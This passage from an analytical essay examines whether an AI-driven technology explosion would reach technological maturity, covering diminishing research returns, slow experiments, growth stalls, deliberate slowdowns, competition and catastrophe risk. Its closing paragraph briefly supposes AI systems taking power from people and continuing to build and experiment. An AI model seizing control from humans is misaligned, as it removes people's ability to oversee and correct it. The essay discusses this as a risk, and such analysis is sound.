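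It also looks smaller once diminishing returns to research are included. Suppose research effort rose in proportion to effective computing power and then stayed at 10²³ times its present level. In the equation MacAskill and Moorhouse use, after about 33 years at that level technology would reach a point that human research would otherwise have taken some 1,320 years to reach. The next 33 years would add only 23 years' worth of progress, because effort had stopped growing while ideas kept getting harder to find. An explosion could therefore end with technology advancing more slowly than it does today.

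This calculation applies an equation fitted to data from twentieth-century America far outside the range where it is reliable. It implies technology about 15 million times as productive as today's, and the equation includes no physical limit on technology that would show whether this is possible.

### Why fast progress might stop short of maturity

Technological maturity requires capabilities close to the feasible maximum, and no one knows how many years of ordinary progress it would take to get there. The distance differs between fields. If the energy efficiency of computing doubled every two and a half years, the remaining 17 doublings estimated earlier would take about 43 years. Large electric motors have almost no efficiency left to gain. There is no comparable measure of how much remains to be discovered about reversing human ageing.

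The best reply to the problem of slow experiments is that average progress can still reach a century's worth in a decade even if medicine and particle physics barely move, since other fields can make up for them. This reply does not apply to technological maturity, which depends most on the slowest important fields. A civilization with perfect software and poor medicine is not close to the maximum in its control over nature.

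Some of those fields involve delays that no amount of thinking could remove. CERN's Large Hadron Collider took 14 years from approval to its first beam. Robots might build the next collider in months, but a particle in the 2,500-light-year collider described earlier would need at least 2,500 years to complete one lap. Researchers can learn a lot from cells, animals and simulations about whether a treatment lets people live to 150, but final confirmation may take a century.

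How much this matters depends on how well theory can replace observation. If the remaining physics has no practical use, and simulations of the human body become reliable enough to replace most medical trials, a civilization could reach technological maturity without waiting for observations. Otherwise, it could have an enormous economy for centuries and still lack important capabilities.

Growth could also stall between one source of improvement and the next. In one scenario that Davidson and colleagues find fairly plausible, better software raises effective computing power about a thousandfold and then runs into diminishing returns. Further progress requires new chips and factories, and growth picks up again slowly. They expect growth to become very fast eventually because the physical limits are so distant. But they deliberately leave out regulation and conflict, and a long enough stall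 would give people time to change course.

### Slowing down by choice, and catastrophe

People may not want an industrial explosion. Davidson and Hadshar note that none of their three stages is inevitable, since people could decide to stop expanding. MacAskill and Moorhouse favour slowing the fastest period, for example by requiring companies to safety-test new systems before releasing them. A country with a secure lead could also slow down without losing it, and might persuade its rivals to accept this by promising to share the benefits.

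Competition would make such restraint difficult. Suppose a country with 5% of world output doubled its economy every year while the rest of the world grew by 3%. It would overtake everyone else combined in less than five years. Other governments would see this coming and have a strong reason to join in, attack or negotiate.

A halt could also last much longer than the people who first chose it intended. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes how a government with automated police and soldiers might no longer depend on human supporters, and could preserve its values in AI systems whose goals never changed. Such tools would make it easier to enforce the permanent worldwide research ban considered earlier.

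A catastrophe could also stop an explosion before it reached technological maturity. Faster progress could bring engineered diseases, swarms of tiny armed drones and much larger nuclear arsenals before anyone had developed defences. It could also start a war, if a country expected its rival to become invulnerable and attacked first. MacAskill and Moorhouse think a technology explosion would significantly raise the yearly risk of global catastrophe for many years, but they don't estimate by how much.

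A higher yearly risk doesn't have to mean a higher total risk, because the dangerous period might be shorter. With invented numbers, a 1% yearly risk gives a total risk of about 10% over a decade, while a 0.2% yearly risk gives 18% over a century. But people would also have less time to notice and correct mistakes, as if the Cuban missile crisis had been compressed tenfold, from 13 days to 31 hours.

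Some catastrophes would end human control without ending technological progress. If AI systems took power from people and kept building and experimenting, they might reach technological maturity. This would meet Bostrom's definition, which covers only capabilities.
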